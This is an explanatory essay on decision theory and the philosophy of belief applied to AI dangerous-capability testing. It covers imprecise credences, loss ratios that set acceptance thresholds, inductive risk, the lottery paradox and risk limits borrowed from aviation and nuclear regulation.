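# How Probable Must the Absence of a Dangerous Capability Be Before It Is Treated as Ruled Out?

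## What it means to rule out a dangerous capability

Developers of advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities before release. A dangerous capability is something a model can do, or help someone do, that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a power grid's control systems or guiding an untrained person through making a pathogen. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the test as measuring where a model stands relative to a capability threshold, the level at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists such thresholds in its own policy, along with the safeguards it plans for each.

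To rule out a dangerous capability is to treat it as absent for the purpose of a decision, and so to take no precaution against it. This decision often comes after a test that did not show the capability. Tests can miss a capability that a model has, so someone must decide how probable its absence must be before it is reasonable to drop the precaution. Most of the tools for answering this question come from philosophy and statistics.

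### Degrees of belief, exact and inexact

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. On the traditional theory, as the philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr describes it, 1 means certainty that the claim is true, 0 means certainty that it is false, and the numbers between are degrees of uncertainty. The model either has the capability or lacks it. A credence of 0.1 that it has the capability, or equivalently 0.9 that it lacks it, describes what a person or organisation is entitled to think given the evidence they have.

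Most claims don't have an obvious probability, as heads does on a coin known to be fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of the claim that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. It suggests a credence of 0.75, but no one has evidence that could settle why the number should be 0.75 rather than 0.75001 or 0.7497. An imprecise credence is given as a range because the evidence does not support one exact number. The margin of imprecision is the smallest difference in probability that the available evidence can distinguish.

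The encyclopedia describes an imprecise credence as a committee in which each member holds one exact probability that the evidence permits. The lowest and highest probabilities are the ends of the range, and each member revises separately when new evidence comes in. Its standard example is an urn of ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown mix. The probability of drawing red is exactly one third. The probability of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two thirds, and although one third is the middle of that range, many people would rather bet on red than on blue. A range can be wide because there is little evidence or because the evidence conflicts, and both are common with a new AI model.

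Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, opposes imprecise credences because he thinks there is no sensible rule for acting on them. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, retells the argument with someone whose credence in rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. One bet loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it stays dry, and a second bet reverses these outcomes. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Yet this person could refuse the first bet by acting as if rain were 80% probable, then refuse the second by acting as if it were 10% probable, and so miss the certain gain. Someone who has a single exact credence and maximises expected gain would never refuse both. Carr objects on different grounds, arguing that when evidence is unclear, it may be unclear which credence a person ought to have, but each candidate is still an exact number.

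Lennertz, drawing on work by the philosopher Sarah Moss, replies that a person facing a decision can accept one number from the range, reason from it for that occasion, and still think that the evidence supports only the range. This seems to describe what organisations do when they have to record a single number, but it gives them no basis for choosing which number to accept.

### Belief, acceptance and the threshold

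People usually say that they believe something or that they don't, rather than stating a credence. The epistemologist Richard Foley gave the name "Lockean thesis", after John Locke, to the view that it is rational to believe a claim just when it is rational to have a credence in it above some threshold. As Foley states it, the thesis leaves open what the threshold is and whether it is the same for every claim or varies with the subject and the occasion.

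A threshold for ruling out dangerous capabilities isn't much use unless it rises with the harm that being wrong could cause. A credence of 95% is plenty for the claim that a model cannot write a decent sonnet, but it may be far too low for the claim that the model cannot help a novice spread a disease, even if the evidence is equally good in both cases.

There is also a gap between believing and ruling out. Every member of a developer's staff might believe, at 97%, that a model lacks some capability, and the developer might still keep its safeguards in place, quite reasonably. Philosophers call the attitude that governs such conduct acceptance, meaning that one takes a claim as given when deciding what to do; it is the notion Lennertz uses. So the number that matters here is an acceptance threshold, which is the credence in absence at or above which a decision-maker treats the hazard as ruled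 out. Unless that threshold is 1, ruling out is compatible with some remaining probability, that is, a probability that the hazard is present after all the evidence is in. (Thresholds below 1 also give rise to the lottery paradox, in which someone rationally believes of each ticket that it will lose while knowing that one will win.)

### Shown, not shown, and shown to be absent

A tester can reach one of three findings: the model displayed the capability, the model did not display it, or there is good evidence that the model does not have it. Public statements often replace "did not display" with "does not have".

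*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that completing a task sets a certain lower bound on a model's ability, but failing one doesn't set an upper bound, because the model might succeed with more training, better tools or a different prompt. To conclude that a capability is absent, testers therefore need both a failed test and a reason to think the test would have revealed the capability if the model had it.

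Toxicologists have long used separate labels for chemicals that nobody has studied and chemicals that showed no sign of causing cancer in good studies. Under the International Agency for Research on Cancer's rules for animal studies, quoted in GreenFacts' *IARC degrees of evidence*, there is "inadequate evidence" when there are no data or when the studies' limitations are so serious that they can't show whether there is an effect. The label "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity" requires adequate studies in at least two species.

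*The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing AI products that act on a user's behalf, proposes something similar. Reviewers would mark the evidence for each claim as supporting, partially supporting, not supporting, contradicting or indeterminate. A finite run of tests with no failures counts as evidence of absence only after the tester has justified the population of situations the tests represent, the method of sampling from it, and a model of how often users will meet those situations. One verified severe failure, however, may be enough to contradict a claim of safety.

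A clean result is a test that ends without showing the capability it looks for. It makes absence more probable if the test would probably have revealed the capability had it been there. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), discussing red teams (groups of testers who attack a system to find its faults), quotes Carl Sagan's line that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Taken literally, the line is too strong, because a clean result can be evidence of absence. However, the increase in probability can be close to zero, and the result alone is not enough to tell how large it is.

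*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the view of a researcher named Righetti that a model which fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe with respect to that risk, while a model which passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is much easier than helping a non-expert make a weapon. Barnett and Thiergart deny that a failure is, on its own, strong evidence of anything. Righetti's inference from failure to safety works if the test is easier than the harmful act, success at the act requires success at the test, and the testers got the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can know they got it. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the quality of the testing effort, and they could agree about a particular test if they agreed on how well it was carried out.

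A further dispute is over who bears the burden of proof when a finding is inconclusive. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, whereas Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, as is common in high-risk industries. An inconclusive finding would therefore allow a release under Righetti's assumption but block it under Miotti and Wasil's rule. A developer that announces it "cannot rule out" a capability is likewise not claiming that the capability is present or absent.

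### A rate, and a credence about the rate

Discussions of test results involve two probabilities that are easy to confuse because both can be small percentages. The first is the rate at which a model produces harmful results, such as the number of harmful answers per thousand requests. The second is someone's credence that this rate is below a stated limit.

Kaur (2026) gives an example in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A model receives 520 harmful requests, the size of a widely used public test set called AdvBench, and answers none of them harmfully. If the requests count as independent trials, the harm rate has an upper bound of 0.57% at 95% confidence. This means that a model with a true rate of 0.57% would get through all 520 requests without a harmful answer only about one time in twenty. The result does not by itself justify a 95% credence that the rate is below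 0.57%, because that credence also depends on what one had reason to think beforehand.

The rate depends on the model and, as Kaur points out, on how the testers tried to elicit harm, how they scored the answers, what kind of attacker they had in mind and how they sampled. It also depends on whether they count prompts or responses. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, stated that in 4 cases out of 328 the model gave a response that was judged worse than a fixed refusal. Each case was a prompt, and the testers had drawn five responses to each, 1,640 in all. Kaur notes that the published figures do not allow anyone to work out the rate per response, which is the rate users encounter.

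A serious safety claim needs both a limit on the probability of harm and a statement of how confident the developer is that the system meets it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could include both in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Its illustrative limit is a probability of one in ten million per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths, and it also asks the developer to explain how confident it is that the system meets this limit. An invented example shows why the limit alone is not enough. A developer is 99% sure that the yearly probability is one in ten million, but sees a 1% chance that it has misjudged the system and the true figure is one in a thousand. Its overall probability of the event is then about one in a hundred thousand per year, a hundred times the limit,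 and nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance that it is wrong.

A model can be said to have a dangerous capability if, under stated conditions, attempts succeed more often than some limit. The credence that the capability is present is then the credence that the success rate exceeds that limit. Kaur also considers a stricter definition, under which a model has the capability if any procedure could elicit the harmful output. By that definition, one reproducible harmful output is strong evidence of the capability. If such outputs are rare, a benchmark run with no harmful outputs is almost no evidence against it, however many prompts the benchmark contains. A developer that wants to rule out a capability therefore has to specify which procedures count.

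### What a claim must name

Nobody can rule out the claim that a model is "dangerous" without first defining what would make it false. The cancer agency limits its finding of absence to the species, tumour sites and levels of exposure that the studies covered. A claim about an AI model needs similar limits, covering at least the harm, the user, the effort spent on bringing out the capability, and the period.

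Ruling out a dangerous capability starts with naming the harm because, as *Evaluating AI Evaluation* observes, most capabilities can be dangerous in some application, and many so-called dangerous ones have good uses. Persuasive skill, for example, can serve a vaccination campaign or a fraud. Naming the harm also shows how the test differs from the harm itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that testers cannot observe whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, but can test whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. The claim that a model cannot help an amateur pass the exam is different from the claim that it cannot help them build a weapon, and the two have different credences.

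Barnett and Thiergart think that a developer's testers can probably get more harmful work out of a model than amateurs can. They doubt that the testers can match a state's specialists, whose abilities are classified. A test that finds no dangerous capability may therefore be good grounds for ruling out misuse by amateurs but poor grounds for ruling out misuse by an intelligence service. However, while a model remains below expert level, a capable state may find it easier to do the work without it, unless the model allows automation on a new scale.

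Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart cite the case of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When a project named Naptime gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. The conclusion that the model rarely exploits buffer overflows was correct only for the original setup.

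The period also matters because people keep building tools after release. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), and a stated amount of further training. Once either allowance runs out, the developer must make its case again.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a finished model. It asks whether the model has capability C, which means enough skill to guide a person with ordinary programming experience and no computer security training through a working attack on an electricity supplier's control systems. The assessment covers users who reach the model through a paid public service and cannot retrain it. It assumes the best elicitation the developer's own staff can manage with current tools, and a claim that C is absent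 must hold for twelve months after release. C counts as present if such attempts would succeed more often than a limit the developer wrote down in advance.

Before any testing, the developer's credence that C is present is 10%, but it could not defend that figure against someone who preferred a somewhat different one. A colleague who gives most weight to the failures of earlier models arrives at 2%, and another, impressed by how well the new model writes code, says 20%. The evidence excludes neither estimate, so the developer's imprecise credence runs from 2% to 20% for presence and from 80% to 98% for absence.

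The developer can be wrong in two ways. If it treats C as absent and C is present, it releases the model with nothing to stop the attack. If it treats C as present and C is absent, it pays for unneeded monitoring, turns away some honest customers and perhaps releases late. It judges the missed hazard to be 1,000 times as bad as the needless safeguards. This figure is its loss ratio, which is the loss from treating a present hazard as absent divided by the loss from treating an absent hazard as present. Kaur defines the ratio in nearly the same way, comparing an unsafe deployment with an unnecessary delay. Like the 10%, the 1,000 is a judgement that another careful developer might have made differently.

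## Setting the required probability from the cost of being wrong

If the developer prefers whichever action has the lower expected loss, its loss ratio of 1,000 determines its acceptance threshold. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls this preference the Bayes criterion. To apply it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by the credence that it will occur, adds the products, and chooses the action with the highest total. In Jeffrey's example, someone thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to bear a skater as to break. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, this person should try the ice.

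### From the loss ratio to the threshold

Suppose needless safeguards cause a loss of one unit, a missed hazard causes a loss of L units, and a correct decision causes no loss. Let p be the credence that the capability is absent, so 1 − p is the credence that it is present.

A developer that treats the capability as absent loses L units if it is present and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. A developer that treats the capability as present loses one unit if it is absent and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is p. Treating the capability as absent is at least as good when

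(1 − p) × L ≤ p.

Adding p × L to both sides gives L ≤ p × (1 + L), and dividing by 1 + L gives the rule:

p ≥ L / (1 + L).

Jeffrey does not write out this formula, but it follows from his criterion. The remaining probability can be at most 1/(1 + L).

| Loss ratio L | Acceptance threshold | Highest remaining probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 99.01% | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 99.90% | 1 in 1,001 |
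| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,001 |

The developer in the invented example therefore needs a credence of about 99.9% that C is absent. If exactly one of 1,001 models had C and the developer could not tell which, safeguarding all of them would lose 1,000 units on the 1,000 models without C. Safeguarding none would also lose 1,000 units, from the one missed hazard. If C were any rarer, safeguarding none would lose less.

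Before testing, the developer is far below the required probability of absence. With C at 10%, treating it as absent has an expected loss of 100 units, compared with 0.9 for treating it as present. For the colleague who puts C at 2%, the figures are 20 and 0.98. Despite their different estimates, all of them should want the safeguards until tests have cut the probability of C by a factor of about 20 to 200, depending on the starting estimate.

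Expressed as odds, the same rule requires absence to be at least L times as probable as presence. This form is useful for checking thresholds that people adopt out of habit. A credence of 95% is odds of 19 to 1, so anyone who treats a hazard as ruled out at 95% is acting as if missing it were at most 19 times as bad as taking a needless precaution.

Jeffrey points out that only differences between outcomes matter when choosing between two actions. L, the loss from a missed hazard, is therefore the harm that safeguards would have prevented, excluding harm that would have happened anyway. If monitoring would stop only half of the attacks on the electricity supplier, L is about half of what it would be with perfect monitoring. L also depends on what the precaution costs, so a terrible hazard whose only precaution is ruinously expensive may have a smaller L than a moderate hazard that a cheap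 filter would stop.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have long argued that a claim needs stronger evidence when a mistake about it would be more serious. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that because no evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends, in his view, on how serious a mistake would be. He compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of stamped belt buckles is not defective. Both are claims that a fault is absent, but an error about the drug could kill someone, so Rudner would require a higher probability before accepting the drug hypothesis.

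In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas traces the term "inductive risk", meaning the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, to the philosopher Carl Hempel. In 1965 Hempel listed four outcomes: accepting a true hypothesis, rejecting a false one, accepting a false one and rejecting a true one. He thought that nobody could define an adequate rule of acceptance before assigning values to all four. The L/(1 + L) rule assigns them losses of zero, zero, L and one, respectively.

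Douglas goes further than Hempel by finding inductive risk in the choice of methods and the recording of data, before anyone accepts or rejects a conclusion. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she describes a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours on slides of their livers. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different cancer rates. Missing too many tumours would lead to weak regulation, and reporting too many false ones would lead to needless regulation, so Douglas thinks a pathologist who is unsure about a slide has to consider which error is worse.

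People who grade a model's attempts at an attack will find some cases doubtful, such as an attempt that gets into the network and then stalls. If graders lean towards "success" because missing a hazard would be so bad, and the developer then applies a loss ratio (L) of 1,000 to the resulting credence, the severity of a missed hazard is counted twice. Graders could avoid this by reporting doubtful cases separately and leaving whoever sets L to weigh the errors.

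The Lockean thesis leaves the threshold for belief open, and inductive risk suggests a way to set it. On a decision-theoretic version of the thesis, it is rational to believe a claim exactly when it is rational to be confident enough in it to justify certain types of practical reasoning. If that reasoning is the decision about safeguards, L/(1 + L) is a natural candidate for the threshold, and a member of staff who is 97% confident that C is absent would not rationally believe it. Dorst derives the thesis from the aim of having accurate beliefs, without mentioning practical costs. On that account, it might well be rational for the same person to believe that C is absent, but the developer should still keep its safeguards.

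### Jeffrey's case for reporting only the probability

Jeffrey agreed that accepting hypotheses would require value judgments, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a sample from a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus, which gives some definite probability that the whole batch is free of it. A doctor may want to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet may want to give it to a pet monkey. The probability might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis for both uses will mislead one of them. Jeffrey adds that using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. He thinks the scientist should give both of them the probability and let them decide.

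Rudner had already replied to this suggestion. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of p is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which could also be a mistake. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. But he counted the objection among the strongest against his view, and admitted that physics books list Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation. Douglas later argued that estimating uncertainty only pushes the value judgment back one level, and wrote that to her knowledge Rudner's critics had not addressed the problem. Jeffrey had addressed it, but only briefly, and he did not explain what scientists are doing when they report a probability if they are not accepting a hypothesis.

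In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Her reasons are practical and concern the form in which advisers have to communicate.

For capability tests, most of Jeffrey's advice is easy to follow. A report that C is "ruled out" does not show whether the credence was 99.9% or 99.99999%, and someone with a different loss ratio needs to know. An electricity regulator might consult the developer's finding when deciding whether suppliers may postpone a security upgrade. If the regulator's loss ratio is 100,000, its threshold is 99.999%, so a credence of 99.95% would be too low for the regulator even if it satisfies the developer. Jeffrey objects to passing on the verdict without the probability. He does not object to the developer making its own decision,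 since he allows that a scientist may judge acceptability separately for each use.

### When people disagree about the loss ratio

Suppose that after testing, the developer's credence in absence is 99.95%. One director puts L at 1,000. Another, who thinks that a long blackout would kill many people, puts it at 1,000,000. Their thresholds are therefore 99.9% and 99.9999%, which means the first director tolerates a probability that C is present a thousand times higher than the second does. Treating C as absent has an expected loss of 0.5 units by the first director's figures and 500 by the second's, compared with about 1 for safeguards.

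The two directors only need to agree on whether the loss ratio L is above or below 1,999, because a credence of 99.95% is odds of 1,999 to 1. Before testing, the odds were 9 to 1, so both directors would have wanted safeguards, as would anyone else with a loss ratio above 9.

If they can't agree even on that, they can still weigh the two possible errors about L, which lead to very different losses. A developer that uses 1,000 when the right figure is 1,000,000 might go without safeguards at a remaining probability of almost 0.1%, for an expected loss of nearly 1,000 units. A developer that uses 1,000,000 when the right figure is 1,000 can waste at most one unit on safeguards. If both figures are credible, this favours the higher one for a single decision. Over many hazards and many releases, however, the wasted units add up, and Jeffrey's complaint about the strictest standard begins to apply.

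Where the disagreement is about facts, such as how long a blackout would last, the developer can average the possible values of L. If it is 99% confident that L is 1,000 and gives 1% to 1,000,000, the average is 10,990 and the threshold rises to 99.991%. The 1% chance of the larger loss contributes 10,000 of that average. Averaging is much harder to justify when the directors agree on the facts but value deaths and delays differently, because they are not unsure of any fact. Someone with the authority to decide then has to choose which valuation to use.

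### Harm with no agreed limit

If the harm could be of any size, L has no upper limit, and the threshold L/(1 + L) approaches 1 as L grows. No amount of testing brings a credence to exactly 1, so nobody could ever rule the hazard out unless some probabilities are small enough to ignore no matter what is at stake. Jeffrey notes the same pattern in Pascal's wager, where a large enough prize makes it rational to act on a very improbable hypothesis. The formula gives no threshold at all if the precaution could also do unlimited harm, say because the delayed model would have helped to cure a disease, since L is then a ratio between two quantities that nobody can bound.

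Another approach, from the statistician Abraham Wald, minimises the worst expected loss without assigning credences to the hypotheses. If the only choice is between safeguards and no safeguards, it favours safeguards whenever L is above 1, however strong the evidence that the capability is absent. Jeffrey calls this criterion "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". He thinks that much caution is sometimes appropriate, but says there is no account of when.

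Regulators take a more practical approach by making the permitted probability fall faster than the harm grows. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a Dutch rule for nuclear accidents. The limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills ten people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills a hundred, and 1 in a billion for one that kills a thousand. Each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the permitted probability by a factor of a hundred, so the largest accidents add little to expected deaths. This works only if someone can estimate such probabilities, and Koessler and colleagues think estimates of risk from advanced AI are still highly unreliable.

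### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and physics

Other fields set numerical limits long before AI developers needed them. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects dozens, with research help from a language model. The list is useful, but it puts limits on harm next to standards of statistical confidence as if they measured the same thing.

| Subject | Figure | What it limits | Source |
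|---|---|---|---|
| Failure that would prevent a US airliner from flying and landing safely | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Rate of harm | Koessler and colleagues |
| Death of a member of the public from a UK nuclear plant | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Rate of harm | Koessler and colleagues |
| Damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per year in the US and Japan, 1 in 100,000 in France and Finland | Rate of harm | Zamalloa-Chion |
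| Risk to the public from a US rocket launch | 1 in 10,000 per launch | Rate of harm | Zamalloa-Chion |
| Discovery in particle physics ("five sigma") | About 1 in 3.5 million | Chance of so strong a result if there is no real effect | Zamalloa-Chion |

None of these figures is a credence that a hazard is absent. The aviation limit goes with the requirement in the US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable". The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the aim is less than one accident per 10 million hours, and that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed less than one per billion hours. The current circular, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has sections on calculating an average probability per flight hour and on justifying the assumptions and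 data behind the analysis. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years of continuous flight, so engineers have to calculate the rate for a single failure condition. The one-in-a-billion limit sets no minimum for their confidence in that calculation.

One-off physics experiments are closer to the AI case, since the laws of physics either permit the disaster or don't. Rudner wanted to know what probability the Manhattan Project scientists required, before detonating the first atomic bomb, that no uncontrollable chain reaction would spread. That probability would have been a credence in the absence of a danger. Rudner had no figure, and wondered whether the scientists had consciously asked themselves the question in that form.

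The figures also vary for the same harm. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which acceptable probabilities range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. They found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had weighed costs against benefits. A developer that adopts one of these limits may therefore be relying on a number with little systematic reasoning behind it.

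### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to adopt limits of this kind, which they call risk thresholds. One might be a maximum increase, in percentage points, in the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage. A company would first choose the limit, then map the routes from a model's capabilities to the harm. It would use this map to estimate how capable a model could be, without further safeguards, before the risk passed the limit. That estimate would help the company set its capability threshold.

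A risk threshold can be converted into a required credence, as an invented calculation for C shows. Suppose that if C is present, there is a 1% chance of a successful attack during the twelve months. A remaining probability of 0.1% that C is present then means a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack that year. Suppose also that the attack would kill at least 1,000 people, and that the developer adopts the illustrative limit of one in ten million per year from the safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues. The remaining probability could then be no more than 1 in 100,000, so the required credence would be 99.999%, which is the threshold for a loss ratio of about 100,000. A developer that adopted both that limit and a loss ratio of 1,000 would be contradicting itself, and it would be better to discover this before the test results came in.

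Because risk estimates rest on so little past data, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions, and use risk thresholds to inform release decisions but not settle them. For example, a company whose estimate exceeds the risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

They see an advantage in fixing the limit beforehand, since companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that the risk they found is acceptable. But a fixed limit gives a company more reason to produce a low estimate, so they suggest bringing in outside assessors and having different people estimate the different steps leading to the harm. Loss ratios can also be chosen in hindsight. A developer whose tests end at 99.5% can then claim a loss ratio of 199, which makes 99.5% exactly the probability required.

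The choice of period and baseline can also weaken a limit. A twelve-month period suits the business year, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would then fall outside the period. For harms that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase the model causes. If companies subtract the risk they expect from competitors' models, each could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

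Koessler and colleagues propose no number and would prefer regulators to choose it, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Whoever chooses it must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how many false alarms to tolerate for each missed hazard. For the last choice, they recommend a "margin of safety" that grows as the harm becomes more serious and harder to reverse. The loss ratio expresses much the same concern numerically. A developer that has already included the full loss from a missed hazard in L should therefore not add a further margin for that loss, although it may want one in case its credence is wrong.

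## How imprecise credences limit where the threshold can lie

The loss ratio gives a threshold for one decision about one hazard if the developer's credence is an exact number. The threshold is harder to set when the developer applies it to many claims at once, or when the evidence supports only a range of credences.

### The lottery paradox

Suppose someone treats as ruled out anything that is at least 99% likely to be false. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. This person therefore rules out every ticket as the winner, while knowing that one of them must win. The philosopher Henry Kyburg published this paradox in 1961. His *Probabilistic Acceptance* (1997) shows that under a stricter threshold, a larger lottery produces the same paradox. For a threshold of 1 − ε, where ε is any small number, 1/ε tickets (rounded up) are enough.

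Suppose exactly one of n possibilities is real. Their probabilities add up to 1, so the most probable one has a probability of at least 1/n, and the credence that it is false is at most 1 − 1/n. A threshold above 1 − 1/n therefore always leaves at least one possibility open, but a threshold of 1 − 1/n or lower rules out all n when they are equally probable. To avoid this, the threshold must exceed 90% with 10 possibilities and 99.9% with 1,000. Since a lottery can have any number of tickets, no threshold below 1 avoids it in every lottery.

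The developer in the invented example has a threshold of 1,000/1,001. In the earlier case of 1,001 models, exactly one of which has capability C, that equals the probability that any given model lacks C. The developer would therefore respond to the paradox by ruling out C in every model. This isn't foolish in terms of expected loss, because safeguarding all of the models would lose just as much. But it would be a mistake to combine the 1,001 verdicts, conclude that no model has C, and stand down the incident-response team.

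Kyburg accepts the inconsistency but limits how accepted claims may be combined. He compares the situation to measurement, where a scientist can be sure that each measurement is accurate to within three standard deviations, and equally sure that at least one of a thousand or so measurements is not. He lets a person draw conclusions freely from any single accepted claim, but a conclusion that needs k of them is only guaranteed a probability of at least 1 − kε. At a threshold of 99%, ε is 0.01, so it takes 100 accepted claims to reach a contradiction.

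Other philosophers want a person's beliefs to be consistent and to include whatever follows from them. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) calls giving up this requirement the "substantial cost" of a fixed threshold. Wheeler (2005) argues in *On the structure of rational acceptance* that a satisfactory solution needs a logic in which anything that follows from accepted claims is also acceptable. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) works out when beliefs chosen by a threshold already have this property.

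Douven and Rott's *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs* compares the plain threshold with two rules that keep beliefs consistent by changing how the threshold works. Under Lin and Kelly's rule, one discards a possibility only if it is much less probable than the most probable one. Every ticket in a fair lottery is equally likely to win, so one discards none of them. Under Leitgeb's rule, one believes a claim only if its probability would stay above the threshold after learning anything compatible with one's other beliefs. Someone who learned that the winner was either ticket 7 or ticket 8 would give ticket 7 only a 50% chance of losing, so one cannot rule out any ticket under this rule either.

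The drawback is that people can believe less. Douven and Rott report how often someone with randomly chosen probabilities for four possibilities could believe anything they were not certain of. With the threshold at 90%, this was possible 78% of the time under the plain threshold, 54% under Lin and Kelly's rule and 16% under Leitgeb's. For a single question with two answers, such as whether C is present, Lin and Kelly's rule gives the same answer as the plain threshold except in exact ties. The limit of 1 − 1/n therefore applies to developers who check each claim separately against a fixed threshold and then want to combine the results.

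### Inferring a threshold from lotteries

The paradox can also be used to measure a threshold that nobody has written down. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, use versions of the lottery to connect what people believe with how confident they are. One can ask a person about larger and larger lotteries until they believe that their ticket will lose. If they do not believe this for 50 tickets but do for 51, their threshold is above 49/50 (98%) and no higher than 50/51 (about 98.04%).

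A developer could ask its directors the same question: if exactly one model in a batch has C and no one can tell which, how large must the batch be before they would release one of its models without safeguards? A director who answers "about a thousand" has a threshold near 99.9%, and one who answers "a million" has a threshold near 99.9999%. Some people may find this easier than naming a loss ratio, and their answer can show that they chose a loss ratio without much thought.

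The thresholds that philosophers propose are low compared with these. According to Douven and Rott, Shear and Fitelson argue for at least 61.8%, several authors assume 90%, and Foley suggests 99%. In a fair lottery with three tickets, someone using a 61.8% threshold would believe of each ticket that it will lose, even though one must win. The same happens at 90% with ten tickets. However, these thresholds were proposed for belief in general, not for deciding whether to remove a safeguard.

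Keefe (2024), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, reports an argument by Clarke that a person may not believe their own lottery ticket will lose, however many tickets there are. Such a person would never say yes, so the method finds no threshold below 1 for them.

### Adding a margin of imprecision

In a fair lottery, we know the exact probability that a ticket will lose, but few claims about AI models have probabilities we know exactly. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, thinks most people would agree on reflection that arbitrarily precise beliefs about many real-world claims are unreasonable. If so, the main dispute is over how imprecise a credence should be in a given case.

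No published work seems to derive a limit on the acceptance threshold from the margin of imprecision, d. The three arguments below are reconstructed from ideas that philosophers have used separately, and they lead to different limits.

**The lottery argument.** With n equally probable possibilities, the threshold must exceed 1 − 1/n. An evaluator who cannot distinguish probabilities closer together than d cannot tell whether a threshold only slightly above 1 − 1/n has in fact been passed. To be safe, the threshold must be at least

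1 − 1/n + d.

With 100 possibilities and a margin of half a percentage point, the lower bound on the threshold is 99.5%. With a margin of one point, it is 100%. In general, no threshold below 100% works once the margin d reaches 1/n, where n is the number of possibilities.

This argument is weak because it uses exact probabilities from a lottery and then adds a margin as if they were imprecise. The margin makes more sense as an allowance for imprecision in the threshold. A developer that puts its loss ratio at 1,000 might on another day have put it at 900, which would have lowered the threshold by about 0.01 percentage points. The argument also works only if exactly one of the n possibilities is real, which is seldom true of hazards, since a model may have several dangerous capabilities or none.

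**The detection argument.** To rule out a hazard is to act as if its probability were zero. A developer that does this while its evidence shows that the probability is above zero is ignoring something it knows. It should therefore rule out only those hazards whose probability it cannot tell apart from zero. Evidence with a margin of d can tell a probability of d or more apart from zero, so the acceptance threshold must be at least

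1 − d.

One objection is that better evidence would force a developer to take precautions that aren't worthwhile. Suppose very thorough testing reduces the margin to 0.001 percentage points, and the remaining probability of C is 0.01%. C is not ruled out, because its probability is well above the margin. Yet with a loss ratio of 1,000, the expected loss from treating C as absent is only 0.1 units, compared with almost 1 unit for safeguards.

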